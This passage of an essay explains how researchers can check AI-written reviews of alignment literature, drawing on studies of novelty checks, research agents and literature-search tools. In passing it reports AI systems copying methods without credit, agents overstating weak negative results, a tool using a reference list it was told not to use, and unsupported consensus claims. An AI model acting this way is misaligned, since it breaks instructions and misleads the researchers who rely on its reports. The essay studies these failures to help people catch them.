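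The objection still holds against the original rules when debaters have limited abilities. Researchers have proved that the new rules avoid it under a condition that may not hold in practice. Separately, experiments so far suggest that whether debate helps judges depends on who has the information.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis: evidence under several names

The researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In 2021 he divided it into three claims:

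- A small amount of information about a system is usually enough to predict its effects on distant things. To predict how a gas will push on a piston, for example, one needs its pressure but not the position of every molecule.
- These short summaries are the concepts that people normally use.
- Many different kinds of minds, including AI systems, would learn roughly the same concepts.

If all three are true, alignment may be easier because an AI system would already have concepts close to the ones people use to describe what they want, though it would still need to act on them.

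Wentworth published several theorems about when such summaries exist. The most thorough criticism is also a forum post, from March 2023, in which Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner restated his claims and proofs and argued that the theorems did not yet support the main claims. They also wanted more precise definitions and more experiments. Some results applied only when conditions held exactly, which they rarely do in the real world.

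Wentworth and David Lorell answer part of this in a later preprint, from 2025, on "natural latents". They consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain the world with different hidden variables. They give conditions under which one agent's variables can be translated into the other's, and show that the result still roughly holds when the conditions are only approximately true. The preprint doesn't establish that people and AI systems meet those conditions.

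Most of the relevant experiments use other names. Machine learning researchers have used the terms "convergent learning" and "universality" when studying whether different networks learn the same features. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. They compared how language models arrange image captions with how vision models arrange the matching images, and found that the arrangements were more alike for more capable language models. However, the highest similarity was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

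In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. Correcting for this removed much of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but left some agreement between the networks on which items are close neighbors.

Even strong convergence between AI models would support only part of Wentworth's third claim. The models learn from similar data, much of it written or photographed by people, so they could converge even if other kinds of minds would learn different concepts. The experiments also don't test whether the shared concepts are the short summaries in his theorems.

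A tool that doesn't index forums might find only the 2025 preprint and call the hypothesis neglected. A tool that found Wentworth's posts but not the 2023 criticism might call the hypothesis established, since the posts contain many theorems and few objections. A tool that found both the posts and the criticism but searched only for "natural abstraction" would miss the work on convergence, and might report that nobody has tested the idea.

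The mathematical results hold under their stated conditions if the proofs are correct. Researchers disagree about whether AI models converge, and the experiments neither establish nor refute the full hypothesis. A reviewer who wanted to call the hypothesis neglected would have to count the work on universality and platonic representations, decide how much of it is relevant, and argue that the question deserves more work.

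## How summaries of a field affect what is studied next

The student spent five months on cross-examination because a review called it largely unexplored. If researchers often choose topics based on reviews, a mistaken label can persist. For example, if a review wrongly calls an idea refuted, researchers would avoid it and nobody would run the test that would show the label is wrong. The next review would then have no new evidence for changing it.

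This can happen only if summaries influence later research. Studies of two older kinds of summary, Wikipedia articles and journal reviews, suggest that they do.

### New Wikipedia articles and later chemistry papers

It is hard to tell whether a summary influences a field, because a breakthrough can lead to both a new encyclopedia article and a wave of further papers. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, solved this problem with a randomized experiment. They paid PhD students to write 43 short articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and withheld the rest.

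Thompson and Hanley then compared the wording of these articles with that of papers in 50 leading chemistry journals. The papers came from the six months before the upload and from a six-month period that began three months after it. They used cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two texts and gives rare words more weight. It is 0% if the texts have no words in common and 100% if they use the same words in the same proportions.

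Papers became 0.0255 percentage points less similar to the articles kept back, presumably because chemists were moving on to other topics, and 0.0075 points more similar to the uploaded articles. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.033 points, which is a relative rise of about 2% from the initial average similarity of 1.48%.

That average includes thousands of papers unrelated to the topic of any given article. The effect was concentrated in the most similar papers, and Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. This is a rough figure, scaled up from an estimated 41 affected papers in the journals of one publisher with 16% of the market.

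The wording changed most in introductions (0.028 points) and less than half as much in methods sections (0.012), so chemists seem to have used the articles mainly to explain how their work fitted into the field. Many of the later papers probably reported experiments that began before the upload, so the study couldn't detect much change in which experiments chemists chose to run.

The uploaded articles also seem to have increased citations to the papers they referenced, which received 91% more citations than the papers referenced in the articles kept back. But there were only 107 papers, and the estimate depends on the statistical model. A regression on the logarithm of citations gave an increase of about 24%, which was not statistically significant. The two estimates may differ because of a few heavily cited papers, which have less influence on an average of logarithms.

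The chemistry articles averaged over 4,400 views a month. Thompson and Hanley also ran the experiment with 45 econometrics articles, but these got less than a thirtieth as many views, too few to show whether the articles had any effect.

### Journal reviews and the papers they cite

The publisher Annual Reviews invites experts to survey their fields. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, used its journals to study what happens to papers after a review cites them. Their data covered 5.9 million articles from 1990 to 2016. They modeled how each paper's citations rose and fell over time, then estimated how much a review changed that pattern, excluding citations from the reviews themselves.

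McMahan and McFarland found that most papers lost citations after a review article cited them. With the other variables in their model set to zero, the first review reduced a paper's citations by about 11% in every later year. Across the papers that reviews cited, the median predicted fall was nearly 40% per review. The model predicted that about 30% of these papers would gain citations, and that roughly one in eight of those would more than double their count. McMahan and McFarland conclude that later authors typically cite the review instead of the papers it covers.

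Reviews could not be assigned at random. Editors may commission a review when interest in a topic is near its peak, in which case citations would soon fall even without the review. The model controls for how often a paper appears in reference lists alongside work that reviews have cited, but this may not fully correct for the timing of reviews.

The reviews also seemed to simplify the pattern of citations in a field. McMahan and McFarland counted two papers as linked whenever a later article cited both. Before a review, the papers it covered tended to form several close-knit clusters with few links between them. Afterwards, more of the links ran through a few central papers, often ones that had connected the clusters.

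These changes were small. Compared with similar groups of papers that had no such review, the average path between papers shortened by 0.11 standard deviations and clustering fell by 0.07. Without this comparison, the estimated fall in clustering was three times as large, so much of that larger fall would probably have happened anyway.

In alignment, a review of debate might cover proofs, experiments with human judges and experiments with AI judges together. A paper that connects all three could become the standard reference, while an objection known mainly to people working on proofs receives fewer citations. A newcomer would understand the field sooner but might miss the objection.

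### Would AI reviews have the same effect?

Wikipedia articles seem to increase citations to the papers they reference, while journal reviews reduce them. This is probably because researchers can cite a journal review in place of the original papers but rarely cite Wikipedia. They also have little reason to cite an AI review that nobody else can read. An AI review should therefore increase citations to the papers it names, as in the Wikipedia experiment, but not to those it leaves out.

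The size of the effect is harder to predict. A Wikipedia article can have thousands of readers, whereas most AI reviews have one. If the reviews cite different papers, as Asta's reference lists often did from one run to the next, their influence will be spread over many papers. But if the models tend to cite the same papers, thousands of private reviews could have much the same effect as one widely read article.

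AI reviews may also influence the choice of projects more than Wikipedia does. A researcher can request one while deciding what to work on, and ask about her exact idea. Mistakes in them are also harder to catch. Wikipedia's editors sent some of the new chemistry articles back for rewriting, but a private review has no editor, so only its reader is likely to catch a mistake.

### How AI agents decide whether an idea is new

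AI research agents can act on a literature search without a person reading the results. Many systems that generate research ideas include a novelty check, which discards ideas that someone has already published. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe a typical one:

1. A language model writes a query about the idea and sends it to Semantic Scholar.
2. It uses the results to write further queries, until it has 100 papers or has searched ten times.
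3. It scores the papers for relevance and keeps the top ten.
4. It compares the idea with each of the ten papers and discards it if any of them is substantially the same.

To find out how much such checks miss, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. When the experts identified a likely source, Gupta and Pruthi asked its authors to confirm the match. For 12 of the 50 (24%), the source's authors agreed that the AI had copied their method or borrowed a significant part of it without credit. The experts reported six more cases that the authors did not confirm. Telling the experts to look for copying may have made them too ready to find it, but the authors' confirmation is a good safeguard against that.

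One proposal described the same method as a published paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty, but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Experts who judged the proposal's novelty in an earlier study did not recognize the source. So a change of vocabulary can hide prior work from people as well as search tools.

Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested whether two models could detect them.

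| Information available to the model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Results from its own searches | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Its memory only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognized a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding it. If they judged the papers they found as accurately as the ones they were given, Claude would have found the source about 58% of the time (51.3/88.8) and GPT-4o about 77% (68.5/89.0). Newer agents may search better, but each copy in this test had a single source, which makes it easier to detect than an idea pieced together from several papers.

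All 480 proposals were copies, so the test could not measure how often a checker wrongly flags new work as already known. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Because the system that Gupta and Pruthi describe discarded only about 1% of its proposals at this step, it can't have wrongly rejected more than about 1% of them.

A stricter check for already published ideas would reject more new ones. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, 25 of them already published. Its check catches 60% of the published ideas and wrongly rejects 8% of the new ones. It discards 15 published ideas and 6 new ones, and 10 of the 79 ideas it keeps are already published.

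A reviewer may recognize old work that an AI agent presents as new. But if the agent drops a new idea because it found something similar, nobody runs the experiment, so the mistake will probably never be discovered.

In alignment, a novelty check that searches only Semantic Scholar would probably pass the student's idea as new when it isn't. An agent might make the opposite mistake and drop a new idea for dealing with obfuscated arguments if it wrongly treated prover-estimator debate as a full solution to them.

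Novelty checks also don't ensure variety among the ideas that pass. Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles of AI proposals and human papers on the same topics and found that the AI titles were about 24% less spread out in meaning. Titles are only a rough guide to ideas, but the result suggests that agents' ideas can pass a novelty check and still cover a narrower area than people's do.

### What alignment agents did with prior work

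In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of five AI agents looked for ways to correct faults such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs. They worked from a survey of prior work that "librarian" agents had written. Before each experiment, an agent ranked a few methods and wrote a short paper on its first choice, with at least five references.

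For some faults, the agents almost always chose the same kind of method. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The researchers attribute this agreement to the dominant literature, but other causes are possible. The agents could see each other's results and code, had only about 30 minutes of training time per method, and were not allowed to use answers from a stronger model. They may also have known the popular methods from their own training. On two of the ten faults, they switched from the methods they started with to preference optimization once it worked better.

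Removing the survey lowered the agents' score on sycophancy from 29.4% to 20.7%, where 100% would mean correcting the fault completely. This suggests that the survey helped, but each condition had only one run, and the baseline in a similar comparison, which tested removing the agents' shared forum, was about six points lower, at 23.3%. The scores also don't show whether the agents tried different methods without the survey.

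Taking away the agents' internet access made no detectable difference. If that result holds up, their own searches added little to the survey and may rarely make up for what the librarians miss.

The researchers also gave the agents in 30 runs a starting idea from an experienced alignment researcher, and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Scores were similar, but this doesn't show how much the ideas changed what the agents did, because the agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try and all of them had read a survey.

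Requiring novelty had a clearer effect. When agents could test only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently new, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a separate test with longer conversations, the new methods did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

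Agreement on one method need not be a problem if a good benchmark shows that it works. Across the ten faults, teams that explored more widely did not score better. But many alignment questions have no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on these questions could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. A shared survey could cause such an error by leaving out the main objection to a method. All five agents might then build on the method, and their agreement would look like independent support.

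Outside alignment, agents have also failed for reasons other than a poor choice of direction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days to work on them and full access to the web. The agents proposed directions close to those in the original papers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and engaged only superficially with the literature. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, partly because the agents had not shown what their work added to earlier research.

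The evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, among other problems, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents presented negative results as substantive findings from experiments too small to support them. If such papers were indexed, an AI review could cite them as evidence that a promising idea had failed.

### How to test the effect on project choice

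None of these studies measures whether an AI review changes which alignment project a person chooses. An experiment could test this with people about to start one, such as new doctoral students. Each participant would rank ten ideas, read an AI review of each, and rank them again. For each idea, all participants would read about the same papers, but a random half would read that the idea was "largely unexplored", and the rest only that the search had found no test of it. The researchers would then tell participants how the reviews differed, and check six months later what each person was working on.

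Suppose 20% of people would choose a particular idea after reading the broad label and 10% after reading the narrower statement. An experiment would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is a lot of people for a small field, so the change in rankings would be a more practical main outcome, since each person provides ten rankings.

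Some participants could also receive reviews that left out forum posts, to show how much those posts matter. Comparing participants' choices would show whether the reviews led many of them to the same few ideas, even if each person considered a wider range than before.

The effect of a survey on what gets studied next is easier to test in AI agents than in people, because researchers can run agents repeatedly from the same starting point. Half the teams of agents working on sycophancy could receive the usual survey, and the other half a version without the papers on the dominant method. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five would cost about $960 for 48 hours, and twenty teams about $19,000, excluding training hardware. If the agents chose the dominant method just as often without those papers, the survey could not be the main reason they agree on it.

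## Checking an AI-written review of alignment research

A well-written AI review looks the same whether the tool found 90% of the relevant work or 10%, so a reader who wants to check one has to do some searching herself. The check has six steps:

1. Write down the question and what evidence would justify each label.
2. Collect works that the review should cover, and count how many the tool found.
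3. Search again by another route.
4. Search separately for criticism and for replies to it.
5. Open a sample of the sources.
6. Record each status with the documents behind it.

### The Spanish plume test as a model

Al Kalbani and colleagues did much of this on a large scale in their test on the 102 Spanish plume articles. The table adds each tool's results to the overall figures given earlier. Two experts scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool wrote them, and the last two columns show each expert's average. A dash means the tool did not do the task.

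| Tool | Articles found | Found after library login | Passing mentions misjudged, of 84 | Exact quotations | Accuracy | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 | 66 | 100 of 100 | 3.7, 3.8 | 3.2, 2.4 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 | 34 | 101 of 101 | 4.3, 3.6 | 4.2, 2.5 |
| Claude (web) | 7 | – | – | – | – | – |
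| NotebookLM | not scored | – | 65 | 94 of 101 | 4.2, 3.7 | 3.4, 2.3 |

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use her browser. NotebookLM answers questions using documents the user uploads.

Together, the tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. They found only 13 of the 35 in the journal *Weather*, partly because its publisher provides the older ones as scanned images, which a phrase search can't match. That journal accounted for about half of the 45 missing articles, which a reader couldn't have guessed from the total alone.

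Codex made no quotation errors, but it misjudged more passing mentions than either of the other two tools.

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. They disagreed about which tool was best and gave the same score only 24% of the time. The prompt may partly explain the low scores for insight, because it contained many rules against unsupported statements and did not ask for interpretation.

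The tools also proposed topics for future research, a task close to judging what a field has neglected. Codex and Claude suggested defining the term properly, tracing the origin of the air across many events and studying plumes that produced no storms, all close to the published review's recommendations. NotebookLM only repeated four gaps that authors had already named, such as how storms start overnight. All three also proposed topics well beyond the Spanish plume. Only Claude separated gaps that authors had stated from gaps it had inferred because the articles did not cover them. Readers should ask for this distinction whenever a review calls something neglected, because an inferred gap may only reflect a poor search.

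### Write down the question and the standard for each label

Someone who decides what counts as "refuted" after reading the review will tend to choose a standard that fits the review's conclusion. Writing down the standard before reading takes about twenty minutes.

The student from the first section has two questions. One is whether anyone has tested cross-examination in debate, and a single document can answer it. The other is whether cross-examination helps a judge reject false answers. For that question, she might write:

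- **Established:** at least two independent groups, using different models and questions, found that judges did better with cross-examination than without it, and a serious attempt to make it fail did not succeed.
- **Refuted:** a test or an argument shows that it doesn't help under the conditions its supporters described.
- **Neglected:** a search that covers forums found at most two tests, and there is a specific reason to expect more tests to be useful.

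She should also list other names for the idea, because one word can change what a search finds. *GUEST* (2026), a set of preliminary guidelines for using generative AI in systematic reviews, reports two title searches for earlier guidelines. The first, for "guidelines" or "guidance", found three relevant papers, and the second, which also accepted "recommendations", found five. The second search also found a large study of how well AI tools assess the quality of reviews.

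Some entries in Arb Research's annual review include alternative names for the topic. The entry on natural abstractions, for example, lists "feature universality" and the "Platonic representation hypothesis". Searching for those names would have led a reader to the experiments that a search for "natural abstraction" alone would miss.

Even a written standard can be bad. If the student requires ten independent experiments before she calls a claim established, hardly any claim in alignment will qualify.

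### Measure recall against a known set

A known set is a list of relevant works compiled without the tool. The share of these works that the tool found is an estimate of its recall. Twenty works are enough for a rough estimate and take an hour or two to collect.

Arb Research's review is a good place to start, although Arb spent only about two hours on each entry. The 2025 edition covers work from December 2024 to November 2025, so the 2018 proposal of debate and the 2024 experiments are too old for its list of outputs. The entry on debate lists six outputs, but *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appears under a different agenda, so the neighboring entries are worth reading too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers areas such as system evaluation, specification and verification, and can provide further works, as can a colleague who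 knows the topic.

A tool shouldn't be marked against a whole reference list, because it would unfairly lose marks for leaving out background and off-topic papers. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) warns that systematic reviews cite background literature as well as the studies they include. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* found that ordinary papers also regularly cite work that is not on their topic.

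Suppose the student collects 12 papers and 8 forum posts, and the tool found 11 of the papers and 1 of the posts. Its recall is 12/20, or 60%. With only twenty works, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 80%. The breakdown by type is more useful, because the tool found 92% of the papers but only 13% of the posts. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that a test of cross-examination existed, finding nothing with a tool that has 60% recall would lower her estimate to 29%. If such a test would be in a forum post, finding nothing would lower it only to 47%.

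Published averages can't replace this check, because a tool may do well on most questions and fail completely on others. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested searches written by a language model on 81 medical reviews. With the original descriptions of the review questions, average recall was 62%, but 18 searches found none of the studies they were meant to find. With a better prompt for describing the questions, average recall rose to 87% and 62 searches found every study, but three still found none.

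Other recent results also vary widely. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, PaperAsk, in which three models missed more than 60% of the relevant literature. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), an AI system that finds studies and pools their results, did better on a small test. It included five of the seven studies in a human meta-analysis, plus three others. After examining the mismatches, its developers counted six of the seven as found and judged seven of the system's eight studies relevant. One of the extra studies was on a preprint site that the human team had not searched. A work missing from the known set may therefore still be relevant, and if it is, the student should add it to her list.

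The test works only if the tool has no access to the known set. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked NotebookLM to search, it used the published list of articles despite being told not to, so they did not score the result. A deep research tool could find Arb Research's review and copy its links, which would give it a good score on the student's set even if it missed everything else. The student can check whether the tool cited the review, and should take some of her known works from other sources.

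She should also ask the tool to list every candidate paper by title. Gemini gave a count of 35 Spanish plume articles that had passed its screening but listed only 16, so nobody could check the rest. If a work missing from the review is on the full list, she knows that the tool found it and left it out.

Even a careful test will probably overestimate recall, because works that experts remember are easier to find than works that they have forgotten.

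### Search again by another route

A second search can find missing work and help estimate how much is still missing. The easiest way to do one is to run the same tool again. For one of the questions that Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta twice, the first report cited 38 works and the two reports together cited 54. But Asta used the same index both times, so neither run could find anything outside it.

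Three other routes are more independent:

- **Searching the forums directly.** This takes a few minutes and reaches posts and comments that an academic index may not have.
- **Following citations.** The reader looks through the reference lists of the most relevant papers, then through the newer papers that cite them. The system in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* that far outperformed a keyword search worked this way, although it also used the full text of a paper as its query. A person needs an afternoon, and may still miss separate groups of researchers who don't cite each other.
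- **Asking authors.** A short email can ask whether anyone has tried the idea, including attempts that nobody published. This is the only one of these routes that can reach unpublished failures. Authors may not reply, however, and those who proposed an idea have a reason to be optimistic about it.

If two routes find *a* and *b* relevant works, with *c* in common, an estimate of the total is

*N* = *a* × *b*/*c*

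Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, and the same formula can estimate how many papers a review missed. Suppose an AI tool finds 60 relevant papers and citation chasing finds 40, including 24 that the tool also found. The tool therefore found 60% of the papers from citation chasing. If those 40 are typical of the whole literature, the tool also found about 60% of all relevant papers, so there are about 100. Together the two searches found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76, which leaves about 24 missing. Chance alone could put the estimated total between about 80 and 120.

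The formula assumes that the two routes find papers independently, but in practice both tend to find famous papers. Suppose there are still 100 papers, but this tendency raises the overlap from 24 to 30. The estimate drops to 60 × 40/30 = 80. The reader now has 70 different papers and believes that 10 are missing, when the true number is 30.

The Spanish plume test shows how large this error can be. Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found 57, so these two must have shared at least 25. The formula gives an estimate of at most 42 × 40/25 = 67 articles, but the actual total was 102. Both tools used the same language model, and neither could easily reach articles behind paywalls or in scanned images.

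The estimate is best treated as a minimum when both routes favor the same works. It can be too high when the routes cover different kinds of documents. For example, a search of journals and a search of the Alignment Forum may have almost no results in common, which would make the estimate far too large. The reader should remove irrelevant works and merge different versions of the same paper, then compare two routes to papers with each other and two routes to forum posts with each other.

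### Search for criticism and replies

An ordinary search for an idea mostly returns work by people who use it. The reader should therefore run separate searches that combine the idea's name with phrases such as "negative results", "limitations" or "fails to". She should also look at the newest papers that cite the original proposal and read the comments under the main forum posts. This takes two or three hours for a well-known idea.

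Expert lists help but are incomplete. Arb Research's list gives one critique of debate, a 2022 post called *The limits of AI safety via debate*, and omits Barnes's 2020 post on obfuscated arguments. For Scientist AI, a proposal to build AI systems that model the world without pursuing goals, the list describes critiques as "hard to find" and points to a comment and a discussion. A search only for papers with "critique" in the title would probably miss both.

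The reader should then search for replies to each objection, starting with later work by the person criticized and papers that cite the objection. An old objection may apply only to an early version of an idea. For example, the obfuscated arguments problem applies only to early versions of debate if the conditions for prover-estimator debate hold. The reader has to check those conditions, since a reply may not succeed.

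Searching for criticism can also make a good idea look bad. Almost any well-known method has critics, and five weak objections take up more space in a review than one strong one. The reader should write down the strongest objection and what result would answer it. If the review calls an idea refuted, she should search just as hard for cases where it succeeded.

### Open a sample of sources

Checking that a reference exists takes seconds but misses most errors. For each claim they check, readers should find the supporting passage in the source and see whether the review correctly reports which systems the researchers tested, how certain they were, and whether the result was their own or came from another paper. Checking 30 claims this way takes three hours at six minutes each.

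A researcher should always check the claims that decide an idea's status. If a review calls debate refuted because of one experiment, checking that experiment matters more than checking twenty sentences of background. She can then check a random sample of the other claims to estimate how reliable the rest of the review is.

Suppose she checks 30 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. With an error rate of 10%, the chance is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. With an error rate of 5%, it is 21%, so a clean sample would not be surprising. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

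(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 9.5%

Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives nearly the same answer, 10%. Checking 60 claims without finding an error lowers the limit to about 5%, and checking only 10 raises it to 26%.

These limits assume that the sample is a small fraction of the claims, but a single review may not contain many claims. The Asta reports that Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa collected had about 74 in-text citations each. If a review has 75 cited claims and the reader checks 30 without finding an error, the corresponding limit is five errors among the other 45. All five could concern the same objection, so a review with a low error rate could still reach a wrong conclusion.

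If she finds three errors in 30, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. She should then check every claim that affects the status, because correcting those three won't fix the errors she hasn't found.

A table makes checking faster. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked the tools for one row per article, with a quotation and page number, so that a script could look up every quotation. In NotebookLM's table, 94 quotations were exact, but only 42 of those were on the page listed. Its written synthesis attributed a referee's comment on a manuscript to the published article, and a person had to find that error by hand.

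Some errors take an expert to catch. One AI-written synthesis described the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, as warm and moist. Several published articles do the same, so comparing the synthesis with them would not have revealed the error. The original definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. To check for such errors in a review of alignment research, a researcher can trace important definitions and results back to the work that introduced them, or ask someone who knows the topic to read the review.

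### Record each status with its documents

The Spanish plume prompt included a request for a "claim ledger", which lists each claim with the sources that support it, the sources that contradict or qualify it, the strength of the evidence and the remaining uncertainty. A reader can keep a similar record, which should group reports of the same experiment and include the search terms, the places searched and the search dates.

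Suppose the student finds Barnes and Christiano's post and nothing else. Instead of "largely unexplored", she could write: "A 2020 forum post reports trials of cross-examination with human debaters. I searched the Alignment Forum, Google Scholar and Asta on 5 October 2026 and found no later test." A reader who knows of a later test can easily correct this, whereas "largely unexplored" is hard to dispute. Filling in a record takes ten or fifteen minutes per claim. The record will go out of date, so she should repeat the search before making a large commitment.

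Medical and social researchers already have rules for reporting AI use in systematic reviews. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) speaks for four organizations that publish such reviews, including Cochrane (medicine) and the Campbell Collaboration (social policy). The organizations support RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use. According to Cochrane, RAISE consists of three papers, on general practice, building and evaluating AI tools, and choosing and using AI tools.

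The four organizations allow authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the quality of the review. The authors remain responsible for the result, and a person must oversee the work. If AI makes or suggests a judgment, such as which studies to include or how strong the evidence is, they should report:

- the tool, its version and the date they used it;
- what they used it for;
- why it is reliable enough for this review, including any tests;
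- any financial or other interest they have in the tool;
- its limitations and how these might affect the conclusions.

Authors who aren't sure a tool works for their topic may need to test it first within their own review. For an alignment review, they could measure what share of a known set of relevant papers the tool finds. A reader who is sent an AI-written review can also ask for these details, and check more of the review herself if answers are missing. The rules cover reviews published with the four organizations, so alignment researchers would have to adopt them voluntarily.

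Flemyng and colleagues also suggest using AI as a second reader. The tool can restore a paper that the person rejected, but it can't remove one by itself. When one person screens abstracts alone, the estimated risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study is 13%. If an AI tool had the same risk and its mistakes were independent of the person's, both would exclude the study about 1.7% of the time (0.13 × 0.13). The benefit would be smaller if they tended to overlook the same studies.

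### Would better tools make the check unnecessary?

Changes to the tools could prevent some of these errors. Researchers have tested some of these changes directly, while the case for others is based on related evidence.

Using tools from several companies helps more with finding papers than with choosing them. Together, the five tools in the Spanish plume test found 15 more articles than the best one alone. But Alemohammad and colleagues found that mixing models does little to change which papers the models tend to cite. Better access also helped more than extra tools in the plume test, since Codex found 40 more articles after the library login.

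The login result is also the closest evidence here for adding forum posts to an index, but a tool that indexes them could still rank them low.

Hiding citation counts from a model isn't enough, because the models that Alemohammad and colleagues tested favored the same papers even without the counts. Hiding them may help more during the search, since some search engines use citation counts to rank results. A reader can get part of that benefit by sorting results by date.

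Reranking for diversity means choosing papers that are relevant but unlike those already chosen. A well-known method, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998, gives each remaining paper the score

*w* × relevance − (1 − *w*) × similarity to the closest paper already chosen

where *w* is between 0 and 1. Researchers have tested versions of this in ordinary search, where it can reduce repetition. For alignment reviews, it has a serious weakness. Suppose a tool has already chosen an experiment in which debate worked and has room for one more paper. A similar experiment in which debate failed has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9. A paper applying debate to medicine has a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.4. With *w* = 0.5, the failed experiment scores 0 and the medical paper scores 0.15, so the tool drops the failure. Papers that disagree about a claim often use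 nearly the same words, so a tool that wants to include both sides has to compare their conclusions as well as their topics.

Asking for the strongest criticism takes a minute and is worth doing, though how well it works is less clear. Instructions about certainty only partly worked in the experiments by Belem and colleagues, and one tool in the Spanish plume test made unsupported claims of consensus despite being told not to. A model can also make up a plausible objection. The request should therefore be for a published criticism, the passage that states it and the best published reply. This makes the answer easier to check, but it can't help if the criticism isn't in the index.

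### A short check and a full one

How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the review is for. The table lists the checks for a quick question and for a decision to drop a research direction.

| | Quick question, about an hour | Dropping a direction, one to two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Question and labels | One sentence and three other names for the idea | A written standard for each label, agreed with a colleague before the search |
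| Known set | Five works, at least two of them forum posts | Thirty works from several sources, with separate recall for papers and posts |
| Other routes | A forum search and the papers that cite the closest match | Forum searches, citation chasing in both directions and emails to three researchers, including a critic |
| Criticism | One search for negative results and the comments on the main post | The main objections and the best reply to each, including recent unpublished results |
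| Sources | Those behind the sentence that gives the status | The same, plus 30 claims chosen at random |
| Record | Two sentences with the date and places searched | A full ledger, which an expert reads before the decision |

The short version can detect only serious failures. A tool with a recall of 55% would still have a 5% chance of finding all five known works. But for the student, a forum search for "cross-examination" and "debate" would probably have found the 2020 post.

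The full version would also have been worth her time. She spent five months, or about 21 weeks, on the project. If finding a serious mistake would have saved all that work, a one-week check would, on average, have saved more time than it took as long as the chance of finding one was more than 1 in 21, or about 5%.

A researcher about to drop a direction has more reason to be careful than one about to pursue it, because no failed experiment will reveal a mistaken decision to stop. If the check leaves the idea contested, she could run a small experiment on the disputed point before deciding. She should also write down what new result would make her return to the idea, and search for that result in six months.
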